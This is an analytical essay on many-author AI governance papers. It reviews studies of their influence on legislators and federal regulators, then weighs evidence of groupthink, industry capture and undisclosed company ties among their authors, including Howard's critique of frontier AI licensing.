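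Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The difference was too small to show that stories work better. Messages about competition did as well as messages about ethics, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) add that this was true regardless of party in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

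These results give some support to the way author groups launch their papers. Expertise attracts attention, particularly where legislators are new to the subject, but a team that publishes only a long technical document neglects another method that works at least as well. The experiment measured only attention, so it doesn't show whether legislators who click on a fact sheet read it or vote differently because of it.

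Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied a more formal channel, public comments to American federal agencies. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can submit comments, and the agency has to consider them before it makes a final rule. The researchers collected 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies. They discarded very short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

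Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the comment was submitted, made up 41.9% of all citations to research articles, and the researchers found no reliable difference in this share between types of commenter. Many-author governance papers usually circulate as preprints, so they can evidently reach regulators without formal review.

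More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis also cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all such citations. Tran and colleagues counted a work as a commenter's own if any of its authors belonged to the commenter's organisation. By that rule, 22 organisations can each cite a paper with 22 affiliations to regulators as their own work. An official who sees the paper cited in several submissions could mistake them for independent support when they all come from its authors' employers.

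The study's title refers to the distinction between honest brokers, experts who widen the range of policies under consideration, and issue advocates, who narrow it. Tran and colleagues treat civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source. This measure is indirect because a commenter can cite 50 varied sources in support of a single policy. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations, and they could not measure any effect on regulators because many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule. They also report a discouraging result from Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment.

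Neither study tests the effect of a long author list. Schiff and Schiff sent all their emails on behalf of one organisation, and Tran and colleagues did not compare sources by their number of authors. Researchers could test it by adapting the legislator experiment, putting one name on some copies of a paper's summary and all 48 names on the others.

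## Groupthink and industry capture

A paper can influence policymakers and still be wrong. Critics suspect two causes of error. The authors may think too much alike to notice their mistakes, and some work for the companies they propose to regulate.

### Agreement within the group

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink in the early 1970s, after studying disastrous American decisions such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He used the term for poor judgment in close-knit groups whose members want unity so much that they stop weighing alternatives. People with doubts keep quiet, and the others take their silence for agreement. Later experiments supported only parts of the theory.

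A group can agree without groupthink, either because the evidence is good or because the organisers invited people who already agreed. In both cases, members asked separately beforehand would have given much the same answers. With groupthink, their separate answers would reveal doubts that the discussion later suppressed. Without such answers for these papers, the evidence for or against groupthink is indirect.

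Janis wrote mainly about small groups that meet often. The 2020 paper had 59 authors, most of whom worked on a few sections and never attended the workshop, so they had little opportunity to conform. The core group that decides the framing is closer to what Janis described. Junior contributors who hope to earn authorship also find it hard to tell that group its framing is wrong.

The recurring names that Brundage mentions are some evidence of a closed circle. Seven of the 2023 paper's 24 authors had co-written the 2020 paper. The outside reviewers overlap as well. Of the 35 people thanked in 2023, six had co-written the 2020 paper and three more had commented on it. Janis recommended consulting outsiders to counter groupthink, but this works less well if the outsiders come from the same circle.

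Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to their 2020 paper that their workshop lacked some voices. They also warn that Western academics and technology company employees wrote many of the existing AI ethics principles, which may therefore not represent humanity's values, and that agreement on principles can hide deeper disagreements. The same warning applies to their own paper, which was written largely by Western academics, company employees and think-tank researchers. But since a group cannot silence people it never invited, the missing voices are evidence of one-sided recruitment rather than groupthink.

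There is also evidence against groupthink. Groups of the kind Janis studied tend to neglect the risks of their preferred option, whereas Anderljung and colleagues list four ways their proposal could backfire, in addition to their main uncertainties. It could slow useful innovation, centralise power, give governments powers they could abuse, or let companies capture the regulator.

The organisers also sought out a critic, Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, who reviewed a draft of the paper and then expanded his review into a long public attack. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) thanks Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung for agreeing to the review and supplying early versions, and especially thanks another author, Yonadav Shavit, for helping to strengthen the critique. A group intent on protecting its unity would be unlikely to help a critic this way. Still, the critique came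 out four days after the paper, so policymakers who read only the paper missed most of it.

### Safety and ethics researchers

Co-authorship data can show how much researchers keep to their own circles. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined two fields that often seem to be rivals. AI safety researchers mostly study how to control advanced systems and prevent catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as bias. Some ethics researchers think talk of catastrophe distracts from those harms, and some safety researchers find ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into a system.

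Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The selected papers had 20,690 authors. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields.

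Most of the concentration in the second figure comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever their field. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. The fields also overlap, since 51% of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both. Better evidence of a divide is that chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

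The study left out preprints, so it does not measure the groups that write many-author governance papers. It still makes one-sided recruitment more plausible, because organisers who start with their own co-authors will mostly find people from their own field. Large papers could also help close the gap. A paper with 48 authors creates 1,128 pairs of co-authors, although many pairs may never have discussed anything.

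### Forms of industry capture

Industry capture occurs when research or regulation shifts toward the interests of the companies concerned. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a very broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which regulatory capture is any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That includes even ordinary lobbying. The article argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the industry. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

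In the simplest form of industry capture, a company's employees recommend a rule that helps the company. For example, an established developer might easily afford an expensive licence that would keep a new competitor out.

Dependence on industry is harder to see, because academics who need a company's money, models or computing power may avoid offending it even if nobody asks them to. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that most of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding or awards from them. Brundage and colleagues (2020) proposed government funding for academic computing as a partial remedy. They noted that companies already donated computing power, but that such programmes would depend on the donors' commercial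 fortunes.

Companies can also influence people they have never paid, if those people come to share the companies' assumptions. A researcher might take it for granted that AI development must continue at full speed, and discuss only how to make it safer. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) attempts to study this by looking for common ideas about AI that rest on the industry's view of the public interest in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony.

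Sam Altman proposed licensing at one of those hearings, in May 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues cite statements from that hearing in their discussion of licences. This shows that the paper engaged with the companies' ideas, but not that the companies captured it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of OpenAI, called at the same hearing for safety reviews before wide deployment. People can also share an assumption with a company because the assumption is correct.

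Experts who follow AI policy think that companies use several of these methods. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 of them about the United States. The most commonly identified channels of industry influence were:

- agenda-setting, in 15 of the 17 interviews;
- advocacy, in 13;
- influence over academic research, in 10;
- control of information, in 9;
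- the status that companies enjoy, and influence over the media, in 7 each.

The numbers show how many experts raised each channel, not how much that channel changes policy. But many-author governance papers are also best at agenda-setting, which is a good reason to ask how much of their text company employees write.

### Company employees among the authors

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, seven of whom worked at AI developers. Brundage, Leung and Cullen O'Keefe were at OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at Cohere's research lab. Gillian Hadfield, who listed OpenAI after three Toronto institutions, and Shavit, who worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI, bring the total to nine.

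The overall figure of 29% understates how central developers' employees were to this paper. Three of the six main contributors worked at developers, as did Leung and O'Keefe, two of the three people who did much of the writing.

The count can't show whether they wrote what their employers wanted. It includes Hooker as a company author, although Hooker later criticised the compute thresholds that governments adopted. It also leaves out indirect ties. Howard complained that many of the authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

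The recommendations are also inconclusive evidence of industry capture. A company trying to avoid regulation would dislike the outside scrutiny and penalties that Anderljung and colleagues propose, but one trying to keep out competitors might accept them. However, the paper includes some protection for smaller firms, such as compliance subsidies, and reserves licensing for the riskiest activities. Earlier drafts, with a record of who requested each change, would be much better evidence than a list of affiliations.

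Such a record would matter most where employers can object before publication. Brundage's outline for running a megapaper includes getting authors' home organisations to approve any policy claims or recommendations. Readers learn from the first-page notes that the employers do not necessarily endorse the paper, but not that some of them may have cleared it.

An employer that reviews a paper can influence it without rejecting anything, because authors may soften sentences they expect a legal department to read. Universities seldom vet what their professors recommend, so the organisations most likely to check the wording are often those with the most to lose from a new rule. But many company employees could not take part without approval, and the paper would lose what they know. The authors could include these employees and still state which organisations reviewed the text and whether they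 asked for changes.

### Howard's objection to licensing

Howard's main concern is that the proposals would benefit large developers, whatever the authors intended. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose AI model is safe, any more than a pen or a computer, because people can use it for anything.
2. A rule that demands safe models therefore forces developers to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
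3. People with full access can study the model, alter it and use it to build better ones, so the few companies with licences move further ahead of everyone else.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this concentration of power is more dangerous than the misuse that the rules are meant to prevent.

Howard would rather regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that many people can find and counter threats. He also thinks there is time to learn before acting, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. His claim that there is time is now the weakest part of his case, because AI has progressed rapidly in the three years since.

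The first step is correct, but a regulator doesn't need a guarantee. Anderljung and colleagues propose matching restrictions to the assessed risk, with no additional restrictions on models that are very unlikely to cause severe harm. They say releasing models openly can be "an important public good". Their proposal would therefore leave most open models alone, but it would restrict the most capable ones, which are the models that worry Howard.

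Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because only using it does harm. Yet he expects people to steal restricted models through blackmail, bribery and hacking. If thieves can take a model before its release, developing it is already risky. Anderljung and colleagues give this risk as one reason to consider licences at the development stage. Howard can reply that theft would also defeat the licensing system, leaving criminals with full access and law-abiding people without it.

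His last two steps are harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold the licences. They suggest powers to prevent abuses of market dominance, and government support for wide access to low-risk, high-benefit systems. But Howard worries about the gap between people with the most powerful models and everyone else, and access to weaker systems would not close it. Legislators have mostly not adopted licensing, so neither view has been properly tested in practice.

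Howard disagrees less with Anderljung and colleagues about industry capture. He thinks officials who don't understand AI have little choice but to defer to industry. Anderljung and colleagues likewise warn that a regulator with too little expertise is easier to capture, and that rules informed by companies' expertise may favour the industry. They recommend hiring experts, consulting many interest groups, rotating staff, and a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they oversaw. They also want detailed input from academia and civil society before governments implement any of the paper's proposals.

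These precautions are sensible, but the paper directs them at governments and does not discuss the influence of companies on the paper itself. The suggested waiting period also does not cover people who move from companies into government, as Leung later did.

### Undisclosed company ties

*Frontier AI Regulation* at least names its authors' employers, so readers can take those ties into account. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) lists only universities and research institutes as affiliations for its 17 authors. It argues that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies, and calls for more research, greater transparency from developers and an early-warning system for AI harms.

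Casper and colleagues found that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta. The other four, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux, had co-founded companies among World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. Casper and colleagues argue that policymakers might have read the article differently if they had known about these ties. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

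In October 2024 Bommasani and colleagues added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own, but they did not say who had which affiliation. When many of the same researchers published again on the subject in July 2025, they listed outside roles in the acknowledgements, including those of Li, Liang and Stoica. They also listed company roles for others from the original group, such as Dawn Song, the founder of Oasis Labs, so the count of five may have been too low.

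The failure to disclose was a fault, but it doesn't show that the argument was wrong or that the companies shaped it. Casper and colleagues themselves describe the supporters of evidence-based policy as diverse and warn against treating them as a single camp. Critics have also argued that opposite recommendations serve company interests. Howard thought strict regulation would protect the leading developers, while Casper and colleagues think waiting for evidence would protect the industry from regulation. Since a critic can find a motive for either position, affiliations are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't determine whether it is right.

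### Keeping the expertise and limiting the influence

The best argument for company participation is that developers know things outsiders don't, including what their unreleased models can do, how much training costs and which safety tests are practical. Without that knowledge, authors might recommend a test nobody can run or miss a danger a company has already seen. But researchers can interview company employees, or ask them to check facts, without letting them help decide the conclusions. The 2026 auditing paper is evidence that a large group can write about developers' practices without including the developers' current staff.

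Research organisations can also reduce their dependence on companies by refusing their money, but they would still have other funders. The 2023 paper's acknowledgements include Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded GovAI. A foundation with strong views about AI risk can affect which questions researchers study. Disclosure should therefore cover funders, shareholdings and paid advisory work as well as employers.

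Disclosure lets readers judge possible bias but doesn't tell them what the authors disagreed about. Authors could show this by attaching dissenting comments, as the IPCC does. They could also publish a critic's reply in the same document as the paper, so that officials who download the paper also get the reply. Including a reply would have taken little extra work in 2023, since Howard had already reviewed the draft.

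Organisers can go further and invite critics to write. Stephen Casper criticised Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song's paper in an article that also thanked them for discussions, and he later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Bommasani. Co-authorship gives critics a chance to change the text before publication, which an outside reviewer may not get. Because it also puts critics' names on the result, they need a way to record objections that the group did not accept.
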